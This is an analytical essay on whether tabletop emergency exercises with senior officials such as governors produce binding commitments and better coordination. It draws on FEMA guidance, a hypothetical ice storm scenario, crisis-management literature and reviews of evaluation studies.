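# Do tabletop exercises prepare senior decision-makers for catastrophic incidents?

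## What a tabletop exercise is and what it is meant to change

A tabletop exercise is a rehearsal in which people talk through the decisions they would make in an invented emergency, without moving any staff or equipment. A facilitator describes the situation (such as a flood or a cyberattack), the players say what they would do, and the facilitator tells them what happens next. Hospitals, ministries, banks and power companies run these exercises, and the US government has run them for decades. Low cost is a large part of their appeal, since an exercise needs little more than a room, a few hours and someone who can keep the discussion on topic.

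Tabletop exercises sometimes include the people who would make the decisions in a real crisis, such as a minister, an agency head or a chief executive. Sometimes these principals send deputies instead. One view holds that tabletop exercises produce binding commitments and better coordination only when agency heads and executives take part. This is plausible, but nobody can test it without clear definitions of "commitment", "coordination" and "take part".

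### Tabletop exercises, drills and wargames

American exercise planners share a manual, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) maintains. Its first volume came out in 2002, according to the preface of the 2007 edition from the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department. FEMA encourages planners to adapt the manual to their needs, so it is mostly advice, but certain FEMA grants require state, local and tribal governments to submit their exercise results, according to a June notice in the Federal Register (2026). FEMA expects 471 filings from 253 governments, each taking roughly 31 hours of work.

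FEMA sorts exercises into those in which people discuss a response and those in which they carry it out. For example, suppose an ice storm leaves a state short of electricity, and the three people who matter most are the governor, the chief executive of the power utility, and the head of the commission that regulates the utility.

- In a drill, the utility's control room practises a single operation, such as cutting power to one district and restoring it.
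- In a functional exercise, the state's emergency centre works the storm in real time, with phones ringing and messages coming in, while the repair trucks stay in the depot.
- In a full-scale exercise, the trucks drive out.
- In a tabletop exercise, the governor, the utility chief and the regulator sit in one room and tell each other what they would order. Nothing outside the room moves.

FEMA's stated aims for tabletop exercises are modest. Players should understand the problem, find strengths and weaknesses, and perhaps change their minds about a plan. The exercise is expected to produce a report and recommended revisions, but the definition does not require anyone to commit to any action.

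The term "tabletop exercise" also covers a wide range of activities. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) reviews thirteen studies of exercises for ambulance crews and others who treat casualties before they reach hospital. In two of the studies, individuals rehearsed a fixed procedure for sorting the injured. In seven, teams were trained in making decisions. Only four covered exercises in coordination between agencies, which resemble the governor's table. Findings about rehearsing a sorting procedure may tell us very little about exercises of that kind.

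Wargames differ from tabletop exercises, though people use the terms loosely. In the US Joint Staff's definition, which Pournelle takes as his starting point in *Does it Matter if You Call it a Wargame?*, people make decisions in a simulated conflict or competition and then respond to the consequences. NATO's definition similarly combines players' decisions, friction from the game's mechanics, and feedback. Pournelle, a former US naval officer who designs wargames, argues that a tabletop exercise lacks two essentials of a wargame, a live opponent with full freedom to act and an assessment of how well a chosen action would have succeeded. Some exercises include a team that speaks for the adversary, but only as a minority voice. He therefore considers the format good for finding out who has authority and whether policies fit together, but unsuitable for predicting outcomes. FEMA's "game" category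 falls between the two, with rules, sometimes consequences, and optional opponents.

The lack of an opponent hardly matters in an ice storm exercise, because a storm doesn't plan its moves against the players. The lack of a judgment on their decisions does matter, because if no one calculates what the governor's choice would have done to the grid, three senior people can leave satisfied with a plan that would have failed.

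### One exercise from start to finish

Planning starts with an objective. FEMA wants senior leaders to tell planners early what they want the exercise to achieve, and wants objectives to have time limits that an observer can check. Its *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* gives the example of city staff sending out a public alert within 15 minutes of learning about a hazardous spill. For the ice storm, the objective might be for the governor, the utility and the regulator to agree, within 30 minutes of the utility's warning, who orders rotating power cuts and which customers are exempt.

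The planners then write a scenario that gives the players a fair chance to meet that objective or miss it. Planners do not normally play, since they know what is coming. They also prepare the injects, which are new pieces of information that force a decision:

- 06:00. The utility forecasts that demand will exceed supply by 17:00.
- 14:10. The first power cuts have switched off pumping stations that feed gas to two power plants, so the shortage is growing.
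- 15:00. The mayor of the largest city announces on television that the governor has promised to spare the city.

During the exercise, the participants discover that the utility chief has been waiting for an order from the governor, who thought the utility decided alone. Both ask the regulator to put the pumping stations on the exempt list, and she explains that changing the list takes a public hearing and 30 days' notice. No one in the room knew all of this beforehand. The facilitator opened the session by describing it as a no-fault setting, as FEMA recommends, so the governor loses little by admitting that he misread his own powers.

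A debrief follows immediately after the exercise. FEMA's *After-Action Findings and Corrective Actions*, a page from its training material, recommends including everyone who took part and asking whether the exercise met its objectives. Practitioners call the players' part of the debrief a "hotwash". The facilitators and evaluators then compare notes separately.

The evaluators then compare what the players did with what the plans prescribe, look for the cause of each gap, and record their findings in an after-action report. Senior leaders "or their designees" review the draft. The participants meet again to try to agree on corrective actions, which are specific changes that would close the gaps, each with an owner and a deadline. These actions make up the improvement plan. In this example, one entry might require the commission's general counsel to draft, by 1 November, an emergency rule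 that lets the regulator amend the exempt list within an hour.

Senior leaders have a role at nearly every stage of this cycle. They set priorities, give guidance, confirm findings and receive progress reports. But FEMA does not require them to play in the exercise itself, so a governor could follow the manual completely and send a deputy to play instead. The manual is weakest from the point where the improvement plan begins. FEMA advises organisations to track corrective actions until they are complete, but leaves each one to devise its own process and timetable for carrying them out.

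### Five things that might change

People who evaluate training often use Kirkpatrick's model, a scale with four levels: reaction, learning, behaviour and results. Some versions divide the last level, as does *Exploring Mechanisms for Effective Technology-Enhanced Simulation-based Education in Wilderness Medicine*, where a change in organisational practice has a rung of its own. That division is useful here, and it leaves five possible outcomes, roughly in order of difficulty:

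1. The players liked it. The governor rates the morning as time well spent.
2. They learned something. He now knows that the order to cut power is his to give.
3. They behaved differently. At the next storm warning he phones the utility before noon, with no facilitator to prompt him.
4. Their organisation changed. The commission has an emergency rule, and the rule outlasts all three of the people who sat at the table.
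5. The real response went better. Fewer homes lose their heating in the next ice storm than would otherwise have done.

Studies measure the lower levels, reactions and learning, more often than the higher ones, behaviour and results. Of the thirteen studies that Prashanth and colleagues reviewed, ten reported reactions, ten reported learning, two reported behaviour and three reported results, with some studies counted at more than one level. Eight also scored how well people performed during the exercise. The reviewers gave this its own level, "2+", because doing the right thing in front of an evaluator is not the same as doing it at work.

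The upper rungs are hard to observe, and the tools for observing them are poor. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response* points out that researchers studying whether exercises helped in a real emergency often have little evidence beyond participants' own perceptions. In DomPrep's *Creating a New Standard for Evaluating Tabletop Exercises*, John Duda and Scott Glick, who work for a company that runs exercises, complain that the industry has no standard for judging whether a tabletop exercise worked. They note that FEMA's sample feedback form collects general opinions without tying them to the exercise's objectives. Their complaint is fair, but their remedy only partly addresses it. They propose written assessments alongside a weighted score, in which players rate statements such as whether their organisation will now respond differently. A high rating on that statement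 is a player's prediction just after the exercise, so it belongs on the first or second rung.

Each level also does not have to depend on the one below. *Evaluation of a consulting training course for international development assistance for health*, which applies the same scale to a different kind of course, treats the levels as having no fixed hierarchy. In the ice storm exercise, for example, a junior lawyer who helps to write the scenario might notice the 30-day rule and get it changed before the exercise begins. The organisation would then have improved before the players had learned anything.

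Changes at the fourth rung also vary in depth. Researchers on organisational learning distinguish "single-loop" learning, which fixes a particular fault, from "double-loop" learning, which questions the assumptions behind it. Adding the pumping stations to the exempt list is single-loop learning, while double-loop learning would involve asking why a rule written for calm weather governs emergencies at all. Organisations often miss the chance to ask such questions.

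### What counts as a commitment, and as coordination

For the purpose of testing the claim, a binding commitment is a corrective action with a named owner, a deadline, the resources to do it and someone able to enforce it. It need not have legal force. An outsider could look for evidence of all four within weeks of the exercise: a person's name, a date, a budget line or assigned staff, and a superior, board or legislature that will ask what happened and can impose consequences if the answer is unsatisfactory.

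The model corrective action in FEMA's own *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* fails this fairly demanding test. A fictional Central City will hold a seminar to clear up confusion among the organisations that respond to hazardous spills. Planning for the seminar is due after 90 days and the list of invitees after 105. FEMA does expect a point of contact in each organisation to take responsibility for the issues, but the entry doesn't include a person's name, any funding, anyone to answer to or a deadline for holding the seminar. FEMA also classifies seminars as exercises, so its model response to a weakness found in one exercise is to schedule another.

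According to DomPrep, players admit to gaps more readily when the organisers promise not to attribute what they say. That seems right, but a commitment needs a named person responsible for it. Organisers can probably resolve this by keeping names out of the record of the discussion and putting them in the improvement plan. This works only if somebody with the power to assign the work is willing to do so afterwards.

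The organisation changes only if the owner keeps the commitment. The general counsel, for example, may miss the 1 November deadline for drafting the emergency rule.

Better coordination is harder to define. It should mean that the organisations act together measurably better in a later test or real event than they did before the exercise. Players' feeling that they now understand one another counts as learning instead. In the ice storm, an observer could time how long the utility takes to reach someone with authority to order cuts, and count the contradictory instructions issued. Both measures need a baseline from before the exercise, which few organisations will have unless an earlier exercise or emergency supplied one.

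### Two claims in one sentence

Read literally, "only when principals take part" means that their participation is necessary for a binding commitment. It leaves open whether their participation is sufficient, and an organiser who spends months getting a governor into the room is counting on something closer to that. Either claim could be false while the other is true, and different evidence counts against each.

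| | Binding commitment made | No binding commitment made |
|---|---|---|
| **Principals played** | Fits both halves | Refutes "sufficient" |
| **Principals did not play** | Refutes "necessary" | Fits both halves |

No number of success stories about exercises that ministers attended can therefore test the claim that principals are necessary, because they all fall in the top left cell. Testing it requires cases from the bottom row, where principals were absent.

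If the claim is taken strictly, a single counterexample disproves either half, which is too harsh a test for anything involving people. Rates are more informative. If 12 of 20 exercises with principals produced commitments, and 4 of 20 without principals did, both halves would be false as stated, but an organiser would still have some reason to invite the governor. Even that gap between 60% and 20% could mislead, because governors may attend mainly for subjects they already care about, and those subjects might have attracted money and deadlines anyway.

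Much also depends on what "take part" means. Suppose deputies play the ice storm scenario, and the governor reads the report a week later and signs an improvement plan with names, dates and funds. He did not play, so the case belongs in the bottom left cell and refutes the necessity claim as stated. It does not refute the weaker claim that someone with authority has to be involved at some point before the plan is final. That claim is much easier to believe, but it gives a governor much less reason to spend a morning on the exercise.

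The same grid works for coordination, with "coordination improved" in place of "commitment made", though the results may differ. Control-room staff can learn whom to call and what the other side needs to know without a governor in the room, so a senior official's presence seems less likely to be necessary for improving coordination than for making commitments.

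## Why the rank of the participants might matter

A governor has little free time, so his staff will want a good reason for him to spend a morning on a tabletop exercise. The usual case for having senior officials take part is that only they can commit money and authority, they need to learn their own legal powers, they should know their counterparts before a crisis, and their attendance makes subordinates prepare.

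Much of the writing on this comes from people who also run exercises and who rely more on experience than on measurement. In *Crisis Simulations* (2004), Boin, Kofman-Bos and Overdijk draw on their own simulations to argue that simulations should be a crucial part of preparing for crises. Paul 't Hart does the same with exercises for Dutch officials in *Preparing Policy Makers for Crisis Management* (1997). Such experience is good evidence of how senior people behave in exercises, but weak evidence of what would have happened if they had sent their deputies.

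### Four reasons to invite the governor

One argument for including senior people is that someone with money and authority has to decide to close the gaps an exercise finds. *Stress tests*, a brief from the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear plant, where assessments had shown a risk from natural disasters such as tsunamis but carried too little weight. In strategy+business' *Leaders Can’t Treat Emergency Exercises Like Just Another Drill*, Eric McNulty, who works on crisis leadership, tells executives to stay for the full debrief because nothing gets an idea moving like a top executive's endorsement.

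This is only a weak argument for having the governor play, since he can sign the improvement plan afterwards or send a deputy with written permission to commit up to $2 million. Principals also can't make some decisions alone. In the ice storm exercise, the regulator cannot change the list of exempt customers without a public hearing, and the governor might need the legislature's approval for any large sum. Playing in person may add motivation, though. A governor who has just lost two power plants in the exercise will probably care more about gas pumping stations than one who reads about them in a report. McNulty has often seen confident, joking executives end an exercise sweating, which fits this idea, but he doesn't show that the experience led them to spend money.

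Leaders who hold legal powers may need to practise using them as well as being briefed on them. Stern (2014), in *Strategic Crisis Management Exercises*, a paper for the OECD's forum on major risks, points out that political leaders are rarely crisis professionals. They have to learn what a crisis will require of them, and an exercise lets them make mistakes while no lives are at stake. A lawyer could explain the governor's powers to him in 20 minutes, and British government guidance that Stern quotes advises players to know their roles before they face the stress of an exercise. But a briefing could easily have missed the problem in the ice storm, because the governor and the utility chief could each have said with confidence that the other orders power cuts.

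A deputy also cannot do this learning for the governor. One pattern that ‘t Hart and his colleagues found across dozens of real crises is that decisions move to small, often informal groups at the top (*Teaching crisis management before and after the pandemic*, 2022). Deputies who take part in an exercise may therefore be practising decisions that someone else will make. Stern fears that subordinates will prepare carefully around a sound plan, only for a leader who skipped the exercises to depart from it during the incident, perhaps without realising. This seems the best reason for a principal to take part in person.

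McNulty gives a related example from the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, where he did field research. The responders could report how they had allocated resources across the whole Gulf of Mexico, but elected officials wanted the figures for each state and parish, and rebuilding the reporting took an enormous effort. He thinks the responders would have learned this beforehand if the officials had attended more drills. That may be true, but they might also have learned it by phoning the officials' staff.

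The case for meeting counterparts rests on another pattern ’t Hart lists. Under stress, people try harder to communicate with those they trust and like, and they avoid people they know less well. A utility chief who has never met the regulator may put off calling her, even if she is the only person who can help. Stern considers such familiarity essential between governments and the private companies that run critical infrastructure, because governments that have privatised services can do less on their own.

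Acquaintance has a drawback too. 't Hart also lists groupthink, in which members of an in-group seek agreement too early and too much. Three principals who got on well at an exercise in October may agree too quickly in a real emergency in January, and they may forget to call the gas company, which nobody invited to the exercise. They could also have got to know one another without an exercise, for instance over lunch, but they would not have seen how the others behave when the grid is failing.

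The idea that subordinates prepare when their boss will be taking part has the least evidence. In *Planning and conducting crisis management exercises for decision-making*, Grunnan and Fridheim (2017) reviewed 12 exercises, seven of them discussions, that they had planned and led for Norwegian military and civilian organisations. Players often ignored the reading material, and those who had prepared well or attended briefings generally performed better. Preparation therefore seems to help, although Grunnan and Fridheim were judging their own exercises, and keen players may both read more and perform better.

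The review did not compare exercises by the rank of the players, so it cannot show that a governor's attendance makes staff prepare. That claim is plausible, but it rests on common sense. It is less clear how the staff would prepare. They might reread the emergency plan or rehearse answers that make their department look good.

### What a senior presence does to the room

Stern writes that players who rarely work with senior leaders may keep controversial opinions to themselves, or guess what the boss wants and agree with it in advance. Facilitators and evaluators face the same pressure, since criticising a minister can be personally risky, and some will leave weaknesses out of their assessments. Suppose a manager in the utility's control room knows that the list of exempt customers is three years out of date. She might mention it to a table of deputies, but she may decide not to raise it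 that day if her chief executive is sitting next to the regulator.

Stern replies that leaders tend to get the feedback they deserve, because those who protect people who bring bad news hear more of it. He also suggests letting players comment anonymously through software, opening the debrief with self-criticism, and giving leaders the harshest feedback in private. These measures are sensible, but they depend partly on the leader's cooperation, and the leaders who most need candid feedback from their staff are the least likely to ask for it.

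A bolder reply is that staff who defer in an exercise would also defer in a crisis, so it is better to discover this in the exercise. 't Hart and his colleagues took this approach, spending at least half of the available time on debriefings about the patterns they had just watched. But this helps only if an evaluator notices the deference and is willing to describe it in front of the person the staff deferred to.

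An organiser whose career depends on a minister will want the minister to do well, and can easily arrange this through the design of the exercise. Stern describes "closed" scenarios, in which the players' decisions cannot change the course of events, and notes that skilful organisers can hide this from the players. Closed scenarios can ensure that nobody visibly fails, but they also have legitimate uses, since organisers with two hours and a busy cabinet cannot follow up every decision.

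Senior players may prefer exercises that avoid worst cases. ‘t Hart met "entrenched reluctance" to consider worst cases, or even bad ones, in the few strategic planning exercises he saw inside governments during the pandemic. Grunnan and Fridheim recorded the same unwillingness in a tabletop exercise with almost 50 participants from ten organisations, so the problem isn't confined to senior players.

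One remedy is to base scenarios on documented crises and change the names, as the Swedish research centre CRISMART does, according to Stern. If a player objects that something could never happen, the facilitator can reply that it already has. This deals well with disbelief but helps less with a timid organiser, who can still choose a mild crisis.

Leaders may also hold back on purpose, because a choice made in an exercise can create expectations. If the governor says he would cut power to the capital before the suburbs, the mayor will remember it. Stern thinks leaders often exaggerate this danger, and that leaving everyone unsure what their leaders would do is far more damaging. He is probably right about a single organisation.

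The caution is more reasonable between organisations. A regulator who admits that she would waive a rule under pressure has told the utility something valuable, and the utility may not want to describe its weak points to the person who regulates it. Organisers can set the exercise in an invented country, which avoids local politics and keeps players from getting stuck in legal detail. In the ice storm exercise, however, an invented country would also have removed the 30-day rule, which was the most useful discovery of the morning.

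Principals also leave office, a problem government auditors encounter when they trace what became of old lessons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the governor, the utility chief and the regulator each have an independent 75% chance of still being in their jobs a year after the exercise. The chance that all three remain is 42%, falling to 18% after a second year at the same rate. They take what they learned about one another with them when they leave, but an emergency rule stays in force. Turnover therefore weakens the arguments from learning and acquaintance much more than the argument from authority.

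The natural response is to repeat the exercise. McNulty asks executives to attend at least one a year, and the US Department of Homeland Security has offered a discussion-based format for newly elected mayors and governors. Stern writes that many of them reportedly received it well, but that doesn't show that it prepared them.

### Fantasy documents

An exercise with the right people in the room can also make everyone feel prepared when they are not. This idea comes from research on written plans. The sociologist Lee Clarke went to Alaska to study the response to the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, he recalls that the town of Valdez, where the Alaskan oil pipeline ends, had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. The oil industry did have spill plans, but Clarke came to call them "fantasy documents", meaning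 plans that promise more than anyone can deliver and cannot guide a response.

The figures he gives are remarkable. For 4,000 barrels of spilled oil, the planners assumed that:

- 400 barrels would evaporate or weather away
- skimmers would collect 1,000
- another 1,000 would disperse
- crews would recover 1,500 of the 1,600 that reached the shore

Only 100 barrels, or 2.5%, would escape recovery and disperse naturally. Clarke would call a response successful if it recovered 20% of the oil, and he wrote during the 2010 spill that no open-water response had ever succeeded. The planners had taken assumptions from small spills in fairly sheltered water, where a clean-up can work, and applied them to large spills with little change. Government officials approved the plans.

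Such plans survive because they are useful for other purposes. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Clarke treats them as symbols of control, order and stability. In a review of the book, the sociologist Guillén (2001) explains that planners liken a rare event that nobody knows how to handle to a familiar one that people handle often, which makes an unknown danger look like an acceptable risk. Electric utilities did this when they based plans for nuclear accidents on plans for natural disasters. In Clarke's account, the plans emerge from conflicts among companies, regulators, courts, local governments and protest groups, not simply from executives trying to fool the public.

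Clarke wrote about plans, and an exercise could fix a bad one. According to the British guidance in Stern's paper, nobody can rely on a plan until an exercise has shown it to be workable, because people place false confidence in written plans. But a tabletop exercise tests a plan only against what the people running and playing it know. Suppose the head of an oil company and the governor of Alaska had talked through a large spill in 1988. One of them would have sent out the skimmers, and the facilitator would have looked up the result in the plan and told them that a quarter of the oil was gone. Both would have left more confident than they arrived. Their rank would have added to the harm, because a governor's exercise reassures the public more easily than one for middle managers.

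In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, Birkland (2009) argues that "lessons learned" reports written after disasters often exist to prove that someone in authority has "done something". An after-action report on an exercise, with a minister's foreword, could easily serve the same purpose.

False reassurance matters more if it makes people less vigilant, because the governor would then have been better off skipping the exercise, rather than merely having wasted a morning. Guillén complains that Clarke wavers on this point. In parts of the book, Clarke says that organisations carry on as before, but towards the end he says that their fantasies make them less watchful and less able to learn. Guillén suspects that the second view is correct but wanted better support for it. Clarke and Perrow, who studied the Shoreham nuclear power station in New York, also lean towards harm.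 They suggest that wildly unrealistic plans, based on little or no experience, help explain why organisations running high-risk technology fail to learn.

Realistic planning can still help, and Guillén notes that Clarke himself reviews disasters in which it reduced the damage. Eriksson and McConnell (2011) argue in *Contingency planning for crisis management* that a response can fail despite good planning or succeed despite poor planning, because planners can anticipate only some of the things that shape it. If they are right, we can learn little about the value of rehearsing from how one governor performed, whether or not that governor had rehearsed. The simplest protection against an unrealistic plan is to bring in someone who can calculate how much oil the skimmers would actually collect, and to let that person contradict the governor.

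### The chance that a gap gets fixed

Arithmetic shows how these arguments interact. Suppose an organisation fixes a gap only if someone finds it during the exercise, it gets an owner with authority, it gets funding, and someone tracks the work to completion. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| | Found | Owned | Funded | Tracked | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 13.5% |
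| **Better tracking** | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 20% |
| **Better ownership** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 24% |
| **Both** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 36% |
| **Better ownership, but players hide gaps** | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 13.5% |

Each result is the product of the four numbers before it. Of 100 gaps, the players find 90, of which 45 get an owner, 22 or 23 get funding, and 13 or 14 get fixed. The other 86 or 87 remain open, even though no single step loses more than half of the gaps that reach it.

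If the governor's involvement raises ownership from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of gaps fixed rises from 13.5% to 24%. Better tracking alone achieves a good part of that increase, and an official with access to the governor might manage the tracking without the governor playing. The last row assumes that deference to the governor also makes people hide problems, so that the players find only half of the gaps. In that case, the whole benefit disappears. A governor who stays away from the exercise but assigns owners to the gaps afterwards might achieve the higher ownership figure without that loss.

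For simplicity, the model counts every gap equally, so a wrong phone number matters as much as a power plant without gas. It also assumes that every gap needs all four steps, but changing the regulator's 30-day rule might need no new money. Without the funding step, the starting figure doubles to 27%.

The most important assumption is that the steps are independent, so success at one does not change the odds at another. Suppose instead that the governor gives owners and money to the same half of the gaps, those on subjects he cares about. Of the 90 gaps found, 45 then pass both steps, and the organisation fixes 27 of the original 100. Raising ownership to 0.9 would not fix any more, because the newly assigned gaps would still have no money.

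The steps could also reinforce one another. An owner with authority may be good at finding money. If funding rose from 0.5 to 0.7 when ownership rose to 0.9, the organisation would fix 34% of its gaps instead of 24%. The value of including a principal, such as a governor, therefore depends heavily on whether the tasks they assign get funded.

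## Measured effects on the people who take part

Most research on participants has measured whether they know more and feel more confident after an exercise than before it, and they usually do. Few researchers have checked how long the gains last. Most of the people studied were health workers, firefighters or students, so it is unclear how much of this applies to senior decision-makers such as governors.

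### What reviewers have counted as success

Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues (2017), in *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?*, collected 86 studies of exercises for health emergencies, 65 of them American. Immediately after an exercise, participants knew more about plans and procedures, understood their own and their partners' roles better, and felt more competent. Organisations most often reported finding gaps in their plans and having a chance to share lessons. This is evidence about only the first of the four steps needed to fix a gap. Few of the studies looked at whether participants' work changed later or how they performed in a real emergency.

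A later review by Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues (2023), *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises*, covers 29 papers, most of them about drills and full-scale exercises. They write that most exercises around the world are tabletops, but they list only three of the papers under that heading. Nine papers used questionnaires to judge success, the most common method. Three used an exam after the exercise, and others relied on debriefs, observers or video.

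Mahdi and colleagues also graded the quality of the 29 papers, rating 24 "good" and the rest "fair". I don't think those grades are very reassuring.

Mahdi and colleagues adapted a scale meant for non-randomised studies that compare groups, yet they gave a case report on two exercises in Rwanda seven stars out of ten. They concede that nobody has shown a long-term benefit for institutions, and that no evidence supports the current methods of assessing exercises.

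Reporting is poor even in work on how to run exercises well. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) found 15 relevant studies, ten of which evaluated a single exercise. Only six gave enough information to satisfy more than half the items on a standard quality checklist. In nine of the 15, the lessons came at least partly from the researchers' own reflections, and several of those researchers had designed the exercise they were judging.

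Reviews limited to tabletop exercises are smaller. Emaliyawati, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 12 studies in *Enhancing Disaster Preparedness Through Tabletop Disaster Exercises* and concluded that the method has great potential for health workers and students. They report 623 participants, but the samples in their table add up to 771. Of these, 421 were students, some still in high school. Six of the 12 studies had no comparison group.

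Without a comparison group, it is hard to know what caused an improvement. Suppose the utility in the ice storm tests 40 control-room managers on its emergency plan, and their average score rises from 60% the day before an exercise to 75% the day after. Some managers will have read the plan because the exercise was coming, and all of them will have seen the questions before the second test. Suppose another 40 managers receive a copy of the plan but don't do the exercise, and their average on the same two tests rises from 60% to 71%. The exercise then accounts for about 4 of the 15 points.

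### Studies that compared tabletops with something else

The best design is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the exercise, so that keen and reluctant people end up in both groups. Emaliyawati and colleagues found one such trial, which Khan ran in Qatar in 2018 with 52 doctors and 54 nurses. One group spent an hour at a tabletop exercise sorting 20 standard casualties by urgency. The other group read an introduction to the same sorting method and worked through 20 cases on paper. The tabletop group's sorting skills were 20% to 30% better, and the group took almost half the time.

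This is good evidence that a tabletop exercise can teach a procedure, but we can learn little from it about coordination between agencies. The same is true of the sorting exercises that Prashanth and colleagues reviewed.

Other comparisons give weaker support. In a study of 74 nurses in Iran, Mirzaei and colleagues compared lectures plus a tabletop exercise with lectures alone. Both groups improved in knowledge, readiness, attitudes and performance, so the tabletop group's improvement does not by itself show that the exercise helped.

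Bistaraki and colleagues studied 56 hospital staff in Greece, including 12 administrators. The training began with a two-hour lecture, followed the next day by a tabletop exercise about a fire inside the hospital. Compared with people who had no training, the trained staff knew more about the hospital's disaster plan and its chain of command. This knowledge is closer to what a governor needs to learn, but most of the difference may have come from the lecture.

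Researchers have also asked whether people learn much less by talking through a response than by carrying it out. A review protocol, *Tabletop Exercises to Assess Prehospital Preparedness* (2025), cites a non-randomised comparison in which participants reported high levels of learning from both tabletop and full-scale exercises, with slightly higher scores for the tabletop. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, similarly found that cheap simulations of hospital emergencies can provide many of the learning benefits of live drills. So the tabletop format probably isn't the main obstacle to learning. A live drill might still expose problems that nobody at a table would think of, such as a radio that doesn't work in the basement.

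### How large the effects are

Studies use different tests, so a gain of five points in one may mean more than a gain of ten in another. To compare results, researchers calculate a standardised effect, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 1 means that the average trained person would outscore about 84% of untrained people.

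A randomised trial by Rohini and colleagues in India tested a disaster management programme that combined online theory with practical simulation, so it did not test tabletop exercises alone. Thirty nurse educators took the programme and 30 did not. The rapid evidence assessment *Effective Educational Programs for Disaster Preparedness and Management* (2026) reports the results as t statistics, which grow with both the size of a difference and the number of people tested. With two groups of 30, multiplying t by 0.26 gives the standardised effect, assuming each t compares the two groups after training.

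| Outcome | Reported t | Standardised effect | Share of untrained group that the average trained educator outscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | 4.58 | 1.18 | 88% |
| **Skills** | 3.14 | 0.81 | 79% |
| **Attitude** | 2.09 | 0.54 | 71% |
| **Behaviour after three months** | 9.34 | 2.41 | 99% |

The first three effects are believable for a programme with 17 units, but the last, on behaviour, is suspiciously large. It is twice the size of the effect on knowledge, although people usually apply only part of what they learn. This might be because the measure followed the course content closely, or because the educators knew what the researchers hoped to hear.

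The attitude result also has a problem. The assessment gives a p-value of 0.003, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about three times in a thousand. But for two groups of 30, a t of 2.09 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04. Either the test was unusual or someone misreported it. The reviewers rated the trial's quality as high, and it has strengths, including a three-month follow-up with no dropouts.

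Evidence of how much debriefing helps would be especially useful. The studies that Chambers and colleagues reviewed favour debriefs, and one recommends adding a "cold" debrief a few weeks after the usual immediate one, when people have had time to think. The advice is sensible but comes mostly from experience. An organiser could measure the benefit by running the same exercise for several groups, debriefing only some of them, and testing everyone a month later.

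### When confidence should fall

Peterson and Perry (1999), in *The impacts of disaster exercises on participants*, studied professional firefighters in two exercises, one involving hazardous materials and the other many casualties. The study was quasi-experimental, meaning that it made a structured comparison without randomly assigning people to groups. It found that successful exercises could improve the firefighters' opinions of their teamwork, training and equipment, and of how well the wider network of responders worked. They also affected how the firefighters saw the risks of the job.

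Peterson and Perry could not clearly show that taking part made firefighters think their plans were more adequate. But an exercise that exposes a bad plan ought to lower people's opinion of it. The governor in the ice storm exercise should finish with less confidence in the state's plan than he started with, and an evaluator who counts a rise in confidence as success would mark that exercise as a failure.

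It therefore matters what people are confident about. Savoia and colleagues (2009), in *Impact of Tabletop Exercises on Participants’ Knowledge*, combined lessons on public health law with a tabletop exercise on avian influenza, and surveyed participants before and after. They were interested in both what the exercise taught participants and how confident participants were in the public health system's legal preparedness. It is useful to separate the two because a health official can become surer of her own power to order a quarantine while becoming less sure that the courts could handle the appeals.

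Biddinger, Savoia and colleagues (2010) report in *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises* that participants in a programme of exercises understood their roles better and had more confidence in their legal and operational authority. The same exercises exposed unclear leadership, weak communication about risks, limited laboratory capacity and inadequate plans for a surge of patients. These findings are compatible, but the confidence scores alone would have made the system look much better prepared.

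### Hospitals that exercise more often

An organisation's performance, scored by someone else, is a more objective measure. Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger (*Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance*, 2013) ran a statewide tabletop exercise about hazardous materials and scored the hospitals that took part. Hospitals that had done three or more exercises in the previous three years scored significantly higher than those that had done fewer.

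Well-run hospitals may both hold more exercises and perform better, in which case the exercises may have contributed nothing. Agboola and colleagues partly address this problem, because they found no relationship between a hospital's score and its size, whether it taught students, its years of experience in preparedness, or the number of recent training courses attended. If general enthusiasm explained the result, enthusiastic hospitals should also have sent more people on courses, and the number of courses should have predicted the score. The lack of such a relationship makes the finding more persuasive, although a study can easily miss a weak relationship, and hospitals may differ in ways that no one recorded, such as having a chief executive who cares about emergencies.

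The test also resembled the practice. According to the abstract, Agboola and colleagues tested hospitals with an exercise on hazardous materials, scored them using an evaluation tool they had developed themselves, and compared the scores with the number of earlier exercises on hazardous materials. Hospitals with more practice may have scored higher partly because they had learned what evaluators look for. The result still suggests that exercises are worth repeating.

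### Who answers the questionnaire, and when

Participants nearly always rate exercises highly. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* describes national tabletop exercises in four countries. In the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85% of participants agreed that they were better prepared for a future health emergency. In Costa Rica and Mongolia, more than 85% responded positively about the exercise's value for coordination between sectors. These responses are participants' predictions. A utility chief may sincerely believe that coordination has improved and still wait for the governor's order next time.

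Ratings this high also make it hard to tell good exercises from mediocre ones. If 90% of players approve of both an exercise that revealed a serious gap and one that revealed nothing, the approval rate doesn't show which was better. Skryabina, Betts and Reedy (2020), in *Evaluation of emergency preparedness exercises*, designed a questionnaire to measure staff perceptions. Standard questions would make exercises easier to compare, but they would still measure only perceptions.

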